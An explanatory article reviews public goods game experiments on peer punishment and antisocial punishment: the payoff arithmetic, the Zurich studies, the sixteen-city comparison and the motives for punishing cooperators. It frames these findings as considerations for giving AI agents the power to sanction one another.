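# Punishment and antisocial punishment: what experiments show about giving AI agents the power to sanction

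## The public goods game and the power to punish

A public goods game is a laboratory experiment in which each member of a group is given money and decides how much to put in a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among all members, regardless of what each put in. Economists use the game as a model of paying taxes, teamwork, neighbourhood watch and other situations where the group does best if everyone contributes, but each member does best by leaving it to the others. In many versions, members can also pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who gave what. This is called peer punishment, and groups that have it usually contribute more.

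The power to fine free riders (members who contribute little or nothing and still take their share) can sustain cooperation among people. That is a reason to consider giving it to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and may have to share resources with people and with each other. But people also fine members who contribute a lot. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game in sixteen cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, and in some of them participants punished high contributors about as much as low ones. The power to sanction is dual-use, because an exploiter can use it as easily as a cooperator. Ideally, it would have an asymmetric benefit, meaning that it would help cooperative agents more than exploitative ones. Whether it does depends heavily on who punishes whom, and the arithmetic of the game shows why.

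### Rules and payoffs

In the version that Herrmann and colleagues used, each member of a four-person group receives 20 tokens per round. The members decide simultaneously and anonymously how many tokens to contribute to a common pot. Each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to every member, including the contributor, so the group receives 1.6 tokens but the contributor gets back only 0.4.

The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, the amount each member gets back for each token put in the pot. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, define it as the multiplier divided by the group size, here 1.6 divided by 4. When the return is below 1, a member earns more by keeping a token than by contributing it. When it is above 1 divided by the group size (0.25 here), the group earns more if the member contributes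 the token. The member's interest conflicts with the group's only when the return is between these two values.

After the contributions comes a second stage. Each member sees what the other three gave and can assign each of them between zero and ten deduction points. A point costs the member who assigns it 1 token and costs the target 3. Everyone assigns points at the same time, and nobody learns who punished them. The same four people play ten rounds. A member's earnings in one round are therefore:

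earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions) − points assigned − 3 × points received

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), a working paper whose journal version came out in 2000, explains why purely selfish players would contribute nothing. Without the punishment stage, each contributed token costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4, so a player always earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Adding punishment does not change this prediction. In the last round, assigning a punishment point costs money and brings no return, so a selfish player assigns none. The other players foresee this and contribute nothing. Since nothing that happens in round nine can then change round ten, the same reasoning applies to round nine and, in turn, to every earlier round.

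The argument assumes that everyone is selfish and rational, that everyone knows everyone else is, and that the final round is known in advance. These are strong assumptions, but they give the experiments a clear benchmark of no contributions and no punishment. A known final round also means that anyone who pays to punish in it cannot earn the money back in later rounds.

### A worked example

One member of the group is called A. The other three each contribute all 20 of their tokens in every row of the table except the last, where nobody contributes anything.

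| What happens in the round | A earns | Each other member earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| A contributes nothing | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| A contributes nothing, and the other three assign A 3 points each | 17 | 21 | 80 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Free riding earns A 12 tokens more than contributing would have. The nine punishment points then take 27 tokens from A and 9 from the punishers, and nobody receives those 36 tokens. The group ends with 80 tokens, the same as if nobody had contributed.

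Whether the punishment was a mistake depends on what happens in later rounds. Suppose A contributes fully from the next round on and nobody needs to punish again. The group then earns 128 tokens per round instead of 116, and recovers the 36 tokens in three rounds. If the other three would otherwise have stopped contributing, the gain is 48 tokens per round, and the group recovers the 36 tokens in one round. If there are no more rounds, or if A takes offence and still gives nothing, the group does not recover them.

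Contributions alone don't reflect any of this, since the pot holds 60 tokens in both the second and third rows, yet the group is 36 tokens poorer in the third. The relevant measure is efficiency, which compares a group's earnings after punishment costs with what full cooperation would have earned. As a plain ratio, the third row's efficiency is 80 out of 128, or 62.5%, the same as when everyone free rides. Alsobay and colleagues therefore rescale the measure so that full free riding counts as 0 and full cooperation as 1. On their scale, A's free riding lowers the group's efficiency to 0.75 and the punishment lowers it further to 0, so a little more punishment would make it negative.

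The cost and effect of a punishment point also vary between studies. In Fehr and Gächter's version, each point removes 10% of what the target earned in the first stage, and points become more expensive as one member assigns more of them to the same target: one point costs 1 token, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. Under these rules, three points from each contributor would leave A with 4.4 tokens, the punishers with 20 each, and the group with 64.4. The same nine points do considerably more damage than in the earlier example, and they take the most tokens from whoever earned most in the first stage. Comparing how much people punished in two experiments therefore requires knowing what points cost and how much they remove in each.

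### When punishment makes contributing pay

Consider a member who cares only about money and is deciding whether to contribute one more token. The token costs 1 and returns 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. If the extra token also lowers the number of points the member can expect to receive, each avoided point saves 3 tokens. Contributing the token pays only if

3 × (reduction in points received) > 0.6,

that is, if each extra token lowers the points received by more than 0.2. With a marginal per capita return *a*, and a loss of *k* tokens for every point received, the threshold is (1 − *a*) / *k*. Over the whole endowment of 20 tokens it comes to 4 points. Someone who gives nothing must expect over four points more than someone who gives everything, or giving nothing is still the better deal. In the worked example A received nine points and the contributors received none, which is more than twice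 what deterrence required.

This condition does not depend on the total amount of punishment. Punishment that falls equally on everyone gives no reason to contribute, however harsh it is. If every member received ten points in every round regardless of behaviour, each would lose 30 tokens a round but would still be 0.6 tokens better off for every token kept.

Punishing contributors directly weakens the incentive to contribute. Suppose a full free rider still receives nine points, but a full contributor now receives five. The free rider ends with 44 − 27 = 17 tokens and the contributor with 32 − 15 = 17, so contributing no longer earns more than free riding, even though total punishment has risen and free riders are punished as much as before. With a sixth point, the contributor ends with 14 tokens to the free rider's 17, and the group is spending tokens to discourage cooperation.

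The condition implies that punishing a contributor by one point should harm cooperation as much as sparing a free rider one point, because both narrow the gap in punishment between them by the same amount. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, note that the economic theory of crime makes a matching prediction for courts, that convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. People may not behave this way, since someone could resent an undeserved fine much more than they enjoy escaping a deserved one. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016), in *Judicial error and cooperation*, tested this in a public goods game where a formal authority fines free riders but sometimes mistakenly fines full contributors or lets free riders off. Both kinds of mistake undermined cooperation, and their effects were symmetric. This supports the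 condition, but the evidence comes from a similar game rather than the same one, and a contributor may react differently to a mistaken fine from an authority than to a deliberate one from a free rider.

The condition also assumes that the other members' contributions stay fixed and that a point matters only as a loss of money. Herrmann and colleagues cite evidence that sanctions with no monetary cost, which only signal disapproval, can lead low contributors to give more. So people may respond to punishment too weak to satisfy the condition, presumably because they feel ashamed. The arithmetic can't be used to predict whether an AI agent would respond to disapproval in the same way.

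### Who punishes whom

Researchers classify punishment by comparing contributions. Under a definition from Herrmann and colleagues, punishment is prosocial if the target contributed less than the punisher, and antisocial if the target contributed as much or more. The definition doesn't consider motive. When everyone in a group contributes the same amount, all punishment counts as antisocial, even if all four members gave nothing and the punisher wanted the others to start contributing. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that some antisocial punishment may be an attempt to get the target to contribute more.

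Some studies compare a member's contribution with the group average. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) include Fehr and Gächter's early papers among these, and place Herrmann and colleagues among the more recent work that uses the punisher's own contribution as the benchmark. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) uses "perverse" punishment to mean punishing someone who gave more than the group average. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) describes antisocial punishment more narrowly, as punishment of the members who contribute the most.

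The labels agree in the clearest cases but can differ in the middle of the range. Suppose four members give 2, 10, 14 and 18 tokens, an average of 11. If the member who gave 2 fines the one who gave 10, the fine is antisocial judged by the punisher's own contribution, but the target is below average and the fine may well push them to give more. If the member who gave 18 fines the one who gave 14, the fine is both prosocial and perverse. Neither comparison is wrong. Comparing the target with the punisher reveals more about who is using the power, while comparing the target with the average is closer to what the target can work out, since in the standard game the target never learns who assigned the points. Below, "antisocial" is relative to the punisher's own contribution unless a study defines it differently.

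Counter-punishment is punishment aimed at someone because they punished first, and a feud is a chain of counter-punishment between the same members. The standard game makes both difficult because members assign punishment points simultaneously and anonymously. A member who wants revenge has to wait until the next round and guess who punished them, and the natural guess is the high contributors. This is one way antisocial punishment can arise even among people who don't object to generosity itself.

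A member who contributes in full but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider. In the worked example, if one of the three contributors assigns no points, she ends the round with 24 tokens, while the two punishers have 21 each. A receives six points and ends with 26 tokens, which is still less than the 32 that contributing would have brought, so A is still deterred. If a second contributor also assigns no points, A receives only three points and ends with 35 tokens, which makes free riding profitable again. Punishment is itself a public good, so members are tempted to leave it to others, just as they are with contributing.

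Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) found, in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, that free riders and cooperators punished low contributors at similar rates. They first classified participants as conditional cooperators, who would match the contributions of others, or free riders, who would give nothing regardless. Participants then played a single round, so that punishing could bring no later reward. Without a punishment stage, the free riders gave 1.85 tokens on average and the conditional cooperators 7.39. With one, the free riders contributed nearly as much as the cooperators. Among participants who met someone who had given less than they had, 57% of the free riders and 44% of the cooperators paid to punish. That comparison rests on 46 people and the difference is well within chance, so it doesn't establish that free riders punish more. But in this experiment, willingness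 to punish low contributors was not a sign of a cooperative disposition, which is a problem for any plan to give the power to punish only to agents that have shown they will use it on free riders.

Instead of relying on its members' dispositions, a group can have a sanctioning institution, a rule or office that decides who may punish whom and by how much. The standard game has almost no such institution. Anyone may punish anyone else for any reason, and the only limit is that each member can assign at most ten points to each target. If three members assign the maximum to the same person, those points are worth 90 tokens, while that person cannot have earned more than 44 from the contribution stage.

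## The Zurich experiments, in which punishment sustained cooperation

In the standard game, anyone can punish anyone. One of the earliest punishment experiments, published by the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi in 1986, allowed groups to punish only their least cooperative member. Japanese participants, in groups of four, could pay into a fund that fined that person. Members controlled the size of the fine but not who received it, so a free rider could not use the fund to punish a generous member. Members could have left the paying to others, but they paid into the fund anyway, and cooperation rose. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups of North Americans and reproduced the main findings. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese had, and cooperated more when there was no sanctioning system. He had also predicted that the two nationalities would differ in how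 much they paid for sanctions, but they didn't.

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner came closer to the standard game in 1992. They used a common-pool resource game, in which people decide how much to take from a shared resource such as a fishery, and let participants pay to fine one another. They also studied what happened when participants could talk face to face beforehand. Fehr and Gächter point out that the same people stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and could build up reputations, which others used when deciding whom to fine. A selfish person could therefore have had a good reason to punish, because a fine that made someone take less in later rounds might earn back what it cost the punisher. The Zurich experiments tested whether people would still punish when they could expect no such return.

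### The first study

Fehr and Gächter ran their experiment at the University of Zurich in early 1996. The 112 participants were students from many fields other than economics. Fehr and Gächter mailed the invitations to students' homes to make it less likely that participants knew each other. A session took about two hours, and participants earned an average of 41 Swiss francs (about 32 US dollars at the time).

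Forty of the students played in fixed groups of four. The other 72 played in sessions of 24, in which the computer formed new groups at random every round. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied by session. The students didn't learn that there would be a second set of rounds until they had finished the first.

The design also kept members of fixed groups from tracking each other's behaviour across rounds, because the screen listed the other three contributions in a random order each round. The instructions used neutral language, calling the shared pot a "project" and never mentioning punishment.

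| Condition | Average contribution over ten rounds (out of 20) | Average in the last round | Gave nothing in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 | 53% |
| Fixed groups, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 | 0% |
| Changing groups, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 | 75% |
| Changing groups, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 | 8% |

All ten fixed groups contributed more with punishment than without it. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of people in fixed groups gave their whole endowment, although the selfish benchmark predicts that everyone gives nothing. In one group, all four members contributed zero in the last round without punishment and 20 in the last round with it.

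Two of the ten groups contributed much less, averaging 13.5 and 10.5 tokens in the last round. The average and spread that Fehr and Gächter report for the lower group imply that two members gave everything and the other two gave almost nothing. So the power to punish did not guarantee cooperation, even under the most favorable conditions.

Contributions also changed as soon as the rules did. In the changing groups that started with punishment, contributions held steady at around 12 tokens, dropped immediately when the punishment stage was removed, and ended up just below 2. In the session with the reverse order, they sank towards 2, jumped in the first round with punishment and climbed to 13. Participants chose their contributions in that round before anyone had punished them, so they must have expected free riding to become costly. Fehr and Gächter argue that this counts against explanations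 in which selfish people learn only from payoffs they have experienced.

The two conditions also differed in what participants saw. With punishment, they saw every individual contribution, and without it they saw only the group's total. The extra information could have raised contributions by itself. Fehr and Gächter checked this in two further sessions without punishment where participants saw every individual contribution, and found that people contributed the same amount as when they saw only the total.

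### Whom the participants punished

In both kinds of group, people mainly punished those who gave less than the others. A member of a fixed group who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the other three received 6.8 punishment points on average. Each point took away 10% of the person's first-stage earnings, so the total loss was about two-thirds. Fehr and Gächter estimate that each token below the others' average added about 0.42 points in fixed groups and 0.24 in changing groups. Among people who gave more than the average, the size of their contribution did not significantly affect how many points they received.

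These rough estimates suggest that punishment deterred withholding more strongly in fixed groups than in changing ones. Suppose the other members of a fixed group give 17 tokens each. Someone who matches them earns about 30 tokens before punishment, so each punishment point costs that person about 3 tokens. Withholding one token gains 0.6 tokens but draws an additional 0.42 points, which cost about 1.3 tokens. In a changing group where the others give 11.5 tokens each, a point costs about 2.7 tokens, so withholding one token costs about 0.65 tokens in extra punishment, barely more than the 0.6 it gains.

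So free riding was clearly a bad choice in fixed groups, but in changing groups it was only slightly worse than matching the others' contributions. This may help explain why the changing groups never settled on a common contribution. In their last round with punishment, the most common contribution was 15 tokens, and only 14% of participants chose it. Fehr and Gächter emphasise that members of a fixed group share a history and can gradually agree on a standard without discussing it, and both explanations could be true.

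People who received punishment points usually gave more in the next round. In fixed groups, people who had given less than their full endowment were punished in 125 cases, and they gave more in the next round in 89% of them, with an average increase of 4.6 tokens. In changing groups, there were 368 such cases, and contributions rose in 78% of them, with an average increase of 3.8 tokens. These percentages probably overstate the effect of punishment, since someone who has just given very little has more room to go up than down. A fair test would compare them with people who gave equally little and were not punished.

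The punishment was not purely prosocial, however. Fehr and Gächter report that between 60 and 70% of it went from people who contributed more to people who contributed less. Some of the rest may have passed between members who had contributed the same amount. A questionnaire after the experiment identified several possible reasons why above-average contributors were punished. Some people made mistakes, which always counted as punishment because points could only take money away. Some very high contributors thought that even above-average contributions were too low. Others wanted to finish ahead of the group, or were taking revenge on cooperators for punishment they had received or expected.

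The Zurich groups cooperated despite this because high contributors received far fewer points than low contributors. That difference came from how these particular students chose to use their power, not from the rules, which equally allowed them to punish the most generous members.

### Punishing someone you will never meet again

In a fixed group, people might punish a free rider in an early round because they benefit if the free rider gives more later. This motive nearly disappears in changing groups. The chance of being grouped with the same three people in the next round was below 0.05%, and participants would not have recognised them anyway. A sceptic could still argue that some people punished in case they met the same free rider again.

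Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions, with 24 participants each, in which participants played six rounds with punishment and then six without. Participants knew that they would never meet the same person twice within each set of six rounds. Their contributions did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary changing groups. They punished low contributors just as heavily and still punished in the last round.

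This is a puzzle for any theory in which people care only about their own earnings, because the punisher pays and somebody else benefits. The social theorist Jon Elster (2005) describes a case in which A punishes B for free riding and B then cooperates more in a later game, which benefits B's new partners but not A. This is why the literature calls such behaviour altruistic punishment. The term describes the effect of the punishment, and the punisher need not have kind intentions.

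A desire to raise other people's earnings does not explain the punishment either. In the last round, B has no new partners who could benefit, so punishing B makes both B and the punisher poorer and nobody in the experiment richer.

The two Zurich economists studied the puzzle in a larger experiment in 2002, with 240 students regrouped so that no two met twice. Participants played six rounds with punishment and six without, in an order that varied between sessions. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Contributions rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over the rounds without it. In the last round with punishment, most participants gave at least 15 of their 20 tokens, while in the last round without it, most gave 5 or fewer. More than four in five participants punished someone at least once, and in about three-quarters of the punishments an above-average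 contributor punished a below-average one. So the earlier results were not due to a small sample or to people hoping to meet again.

### Anger and strong reciprocity

Fehr and Gächter propose that anger explains the punishment. They draw on an idea from the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, that emotions make threats credible. A purely calculating person has no reason to carry out a threat to punish once the free riding has happened, so nobody needs to take the threat seriously. Someone who gets angry may carry it out even at a loss, and other people know this.

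To test this, they described a game to 33 people who had not taken part in the main experiments. In one version, the respondent gives 16 tokens, two other members give 14 and 18, and the fourth gives 2. The respondent then happens to meet the fourth member. Respondents rated the anger they would feel from 1 to 7, and the median was 6. When the first three contributions were only 5, 3 and 7 tokens, the median fell to 4, although the fourth member still gave 2. The anger depended on how far the free rider fell short of the others, not just on how little the free rider gave. Respondents who imagined being the free rider in a generous group expected even more anger, with a median of 7.

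The pattern fits the behaviour in the main experiment quite well. Participants also punished more when the gap was larger, and if people expect free riding to make others angry, that would help explain why contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible. But the evidence is indirect. The respondents rated imaginary situations and had no chance to punish anyone, and nobody measured the anger of the people who did punish. A person who calmly believed that free riders deserve to lose money would produce much the same pattern. Even if anger is the immediate cause, Fehr and Gächter explicitly leave open why people evolved to react this way.

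In *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002) generalise from these findings, arguing that many people show strong reciprocity, a tendency to cooperate voluntarily when treated fairly and to punish those who do not cooperate. Unlike ordinary tit-for-tat, strong reciprocity persists even when there is nothing to gain later. Fehr and colleagues argue that it can produce almost universal cooperation.

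Punishment can sustain cooperation even when only some people are strong reciprocators. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which some people dislike unfair outcomes and others are selfish. Without punishment, a selfish minority can make cooperation collapse, because fair-minded members can respond to free riding only by ceasing to contribute themselves. If members can punish each other, even a fair-minded minority can keep everyone contributing in full.

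This result is about as encouraging as possible on whether punishment has an asymmetric benefit. It relies on the assumption that people who are willing to pay to punish also want cooperation. Strong reciprocity includes this assumption by treating cooperating and punishing as two parts of one disposition. But the free riders in the experiment by Weber, Weisel and Gächter were also willing to punish, so people can be willing to punish without being willing to cooperate, and those with the strongest urge to punish may not always target free riders.

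### The price and force of a punishment point

How much people punish also depends on what punishment costs them and what it costs the target. Egas and Riedl (2005), in *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation*, varied both costs in groups of three, using participants from beyond the usual student population. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 or 3 units of money and the target 1 or 3.

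| Cost to the punisher | Loss to the target | Did punishment maintain cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 1 | No |

Punishment sustained cooperation only when each point cost little and had a large impact, as in the 2002 Zurich study. Weaker points deter less, and people buy fewer points when each one costs more. Egas and Riedl conclude that the decision to punish mixes emotion with a calculation of cost and impact, which suggests that anger is only part of the explanation.

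In a related experiment from 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann kept the price of a punishment point at 1 and varied the target's loss per point from 1 to 4. Contributions rose with each increase in the loss. They came close to the maximum when the loss was 4. When it was 1, they declined over the rounds much as they do without punishment.

In these experiments, peer punishment sustained cooperation when a punisher could destroy about three times as much as they spent, and it would be misleading to state the finding without that condition. Whoever sets up a sanctioning system has to choose this ratio. The choice is difficult because a higher ratio makes every punishment more damaging, including antisocial punishment of contributors.

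### What the design left out

The Zurich participants could punish with almost no risk of revenge, because nobody learned who had assigned which points. Outside the laboratory, people often know who reported or fined them. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, note that punishment often fails to make groups better off when its targets can retaliate. If AI agents' actions leave a visible record, an agent that sanctions another could easily become a target itself.

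Members also knew exactly how much each of them had contributed, so nobody could hide free riding or punish a contributor by mistake. All members had the same endowment and the same power to punish, so no free rider was too strong for the rest of the group to discipline.

The participants also came from a narrow range of societies. Both Zurich studies used university students in one Swiss city, and even the studies in Japan and North America covered only rich industrial countries. Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer ran similar games in a foraging society (*Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment*, 2016). Punishment raised cooperation there too, but giving people a chance to build a good reputation, without punishment, produced larger economic gains. This is some evidence that punishment's effect on cooperation isn't limited to students in rich countries, but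 we can infer little from it about whether people elsewhere would be as restrained as the Zurich students in punishing those who gave the most.

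## Sixteen cities, some of which punished cooperators

The Zurich students mostly spared the people who gave the most, but students elsewhere sometimes punished them. Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities. They recruited students of similar age and mostly middle-class background, so that differences in results between cities would not simply reflect who took part. Each group played ten rounds of the standard game with punishment and ten without.

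Students in all sixteen cities paid to punish people who had given less than themselves. Spending on this punishment differed little between cities, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). In Boston, participants spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing someone who had given 11 to 20 tokens less than they had, and 0.96 tokens punishing someone who had given 1 to 10 less.

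Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne and heaviest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. The table lists average contributions, out of 20 tokens, starting with the city that had the least antisocial punishment.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
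| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

The power to punish raised contributions in eleven cities, with at least weak statistical significance, and made no significant difference in the other five. It prevented the decline over the rounds that occurred almost everywhere without punishment, but contributions settled at very different levels across cities. Cities with more antisocial punishment strongly tended to have lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

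Punishment failed in some cities where students had cooperated relatively well without it. Without punishment, students in Muscat and Dnipropetrovsk gave more than students in Boston and Zurich, and students in Melbourne gave the least of all. Based on the averages in the table, the rank correlation between contributions without punishment and contributions with it is only about 0.3 across the sixteen cities. A group's cooperation before it could punish would therefore have been a poor predictor of its cooperation afterwards.

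In fifteen of the sixteen cities, free riders (people who had given less than their group's average) gave more after others punished them, but the increase was statistically significant in only eleven. The increase per punishment point received was smaller in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.87). The deterrence condition predicts this, since a free rider who expects to be fined for giving more as well has less reason to change.

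### The group regression

Herrmann and colleagues also compared individual groups. They used the 273 groups whose contributions varied at all, and estimated how each group's average contribution in rounds two to ten related to its first-round contribution and to the two kinds of punishment. The result was:

contribution = 5.06 + 0.78 × (first-round contribution) + 0.52 × (punishment of free riders) − 2.25 × (antisocial punishment)

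If two groups start at the same level and punish free riders equally, but one averages half a point more antisocial punishment, the equation predicts that this group will contribute about 1.1 tokens less per member in the remaining rounds. A full point would be a very large difference, because every city's average was below about 1.2.

When the equation includes a separate constant for each city, which in effect limits the comparison to groups within the same city, a point of antisocial punishment does about 2.6 times as much harm as a point of prosocial punishment does good (1.26 versus 0.48). Without those constants, the ratio is about four to one (2.25 versus 0.52), partly because of differences between cities that have nothing to do with punishment.

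Neither ratio is precise. The prosocial estimate has a standard error of 0.20, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. With the city constants included, the gap between the effects is only about twice its standard error, if the two estimates are independent. The gap matters because the deterrence condition implies the effects should be equal, and Markussen, Putterman and Tyran found them equal when an authority made the mistakes. The regression is some evidence that people react more strongly to undeserved punishment from peers, but it does not settle the question.

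It also describes a correlation, because nobody assigned groups at random to have more or less antisocial punishment. Low contributions might cause such punishment, for example if members of a failing group get angry and lash out. The prosocial estimate is distorted because a group that cooperates fully has high contributions but almost no prosocial punishment, since it has no free riders to punish. This makes punishing free riders look less useful than it is, and inflates the ratio.

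Timing doesn't resolve this either, because the cities that went on to spend the most on antisocial punishment already contributed less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had experienced it (a rank correlation of −0.78). Perhaps their students foresaw that others would fine them for generosity, just as the Zurich students foresaw fines for free riding. Or perhaps they already expected little from one another, and the antisocial punishment partly resulted from that.

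### Who counts as a cooperator

Antisocial punishment includes fining someone who contributed the same amount as the punisher, and fining a below-average contributor who still gave more than the punisher. How often people can do the latter depends on how contributions are spread within a group, so a city could have more antisocial punishment even if its people were no more hostile to cooperators.

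In the appendix to *When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, Fu and Putterman (2018) checked this by looking at targets who gave less than their group's average but at least as much as the punisher. Such targets made up 11.8% of all opportunities to punish in the more antisocial cities and 5.8% in the others, and participants punished them in 28.5% and 16.5% of those cases, respectively. This kind of punishment was therefore about three and a half times as common in the more antisocial cities. Slightly more than half of that difference arose because such targets were more common there, and the rest came from a greater readiness to punish them, so the definition exaggerates a real difference between cities.

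*Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2024) avoided the problem by ignoring the punisher's contribution and testing only whether people who gave more received less punishment. They did in fourteen of the sixteen cities. Each extra token contributed generally went with 0.05 to 0.10 tokens less punishment. Riyadh and Muscat showed no significant relationship, and giving more did not attract more punishment in any city. If those amounts are what each of the other three members assigned, an extra token reduced the contributor's punishment by 0.15 to 0.30 points in total. That range includes the 0.2 points needed to make contributing profitable.

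So even in Athens, where average contributions were the lowest, punishment fell more heavily on low contributors than on high ones. The difference may just have been too small to make contributing worthwhile. This is less alarming than societies turning on their most generous members, but the practical result is similar for a designer, because sanctions still cost money even when they fall only slightly more on low contributors.

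Andrews also found that in many cities people who contributed were no more likely to punish than people who gave nothing. Full contributors were more likely than complete free riders to punish someone who gave nothing, but free riders did so too. Low contributors were more willing than high contributors to punish someone who had given all 20 tokens. Weber, Weisel and Gächter had found that free riders punish low contributors, and Andrews's results extend that finding to a much wider range of societies.

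### Motives for punishing a contributor

Revenge has the most direct support in the sixteen-city data. Participants who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, even after Herrmann and colleagues controlled for the punisher's and the target's contributions. The effect was highly significant in seven cities, weakly significant in two and not significant in the other seven.

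But revenge for earlier fines can't explain all antisocial punishment. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers point out in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that it occurred in the first round, before anyone had been fined. Low contributors might still have fined people they expected to punish them, so the first round doesn't rule out every form of retaliation. Experiments in which people can see who fined them and punish them in return test for revenge more directly.

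In *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, Otto (2026) compared 128 preindustrial societies and 272 regions in 46 present-day countries. People relied more on revenge to enforce cooperation where they held honour beliefs, under which someone who is wronged loses standing until they respond. A person with such beliefs might see even a fine for free riding as an insult they must answer. This is speculative because Otto studied revenge against people who cheat, not against people who punish cheats.

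Some antisocial fines may be meant to make the target contribute more. Bryson and colleagues describe cases where the lowest contributor punished the second-lowest, apparently to make that person give more while the punisher kept free riding. Herrmann and colleagues found that in most cities, people who gave more received less antisocial punishment. This fits the motive, since someone who gives all 20 tokens has nothing left to add.

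These fines may not have discouraged their targets much, either. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) report in *Homo homini lupus?*, a review, that in twelve of the sixteen cities, people who received antisocial punishment did not contribute less afterwards. They suggest that the targets may have assumed the fine came from a more generous member and was deserved. The four exceptions were Bonn, Minsk, Samara and Istanbul. So if antisocial punishment kept cooperation low in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, it probably did so by leaving low contributors with little reason to give more, rather than by making generous members give less.

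People can also punish to get ahead of others. A member who spends 1 token to remove 3 from a target gains 2 tokens relative to the target, whatever the target contributed. This would appeal to anyone who cares about relative earnings or enjoys dominating others. If that is their motive, they should stop punishing when it costs them as much as it takes from the target, because they would then gain nothing on the target and fall behind everyone else.

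Relative earnings explain some antisocial punishment, but some people punish contributors even when it makes them fall behind. Sylwester and colleagues report that antisocial punishment disappeared when Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2005) set the cost of punishing equal to the damage in an experiment with Swiss participants. In the Egas and Riedl experiment, it made up 28% of all punishment when a point cost 1 and removed 3, about 20% when the cost equalled the damage, and still 13% when a point cost three times what it removed. Jeffrey Carpenter (2007) found that American free riders who punished cooperators ignored the price.

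Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishers want status. They see antisocial punishment as a form of aggression that benefits people whose well-being depends more on their rank within the group than on how well the group does. But nobody in the standard game could see who had punished whom, so nobody could gain status from it. For the theory to hold, people must bring habits from situations where aggression is visible into a laboratory where it isn't. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test with these data.

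In *Why Hate the Good Guy?*, Pleasant and Barclay (2018) tested a more specific form of competition, in which people compete to be chosen as partners. People generally prefer generous partners, so someone who wants to be chosen can either become more generous or make their rivals less generous. The study compared ordinary groups with groups whose members were competing for partners. According to its published data notes, the competitive condition included observers who neither contributed nor punished but took part in a trust game, in which one person decides whether to entrust money to another. There was more antisocial punishment when people were competing.

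This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters created the competition themselves. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) reports in *You're Making Us Look Bad!* that they also checked whether confusion about the rules, differences in contributions or retaliation could explain the result. Such competition does not explain antisocial punishment in the standard game, where nobody chooses a partner, unless people are again acting out of habit. But if AI agents compete for users or tasks, their situation is closer to Pleasant and Barclay's competitive groups than to the standard game, and they would have a reason to punish any agent that makes the others look bad.

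People might also punish anyone who gives more or less than most of the group, but one experiment counts against this explanation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) varied how many people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. If conformity were the motive, people should punish cooperators most when cooperation is rare. Instead, antisocial punishment was more frequent when cooperation was common, which fits dislike of do-gooders rather better. Pressure to conform could still be stronger in larger groups than in pairs.

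Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people distrust strangers or anyone who seems too generous. In collectivist societies, people deal mainly with a close network of family and friends, so they may see the strangers in an experiment as outsiders and resent punishment from them more. Antisocial punishment was higher in the more collectivist countries. Bryson and colleagues similarly propose that people hold back from punishing contributors they regard as members of their own group.

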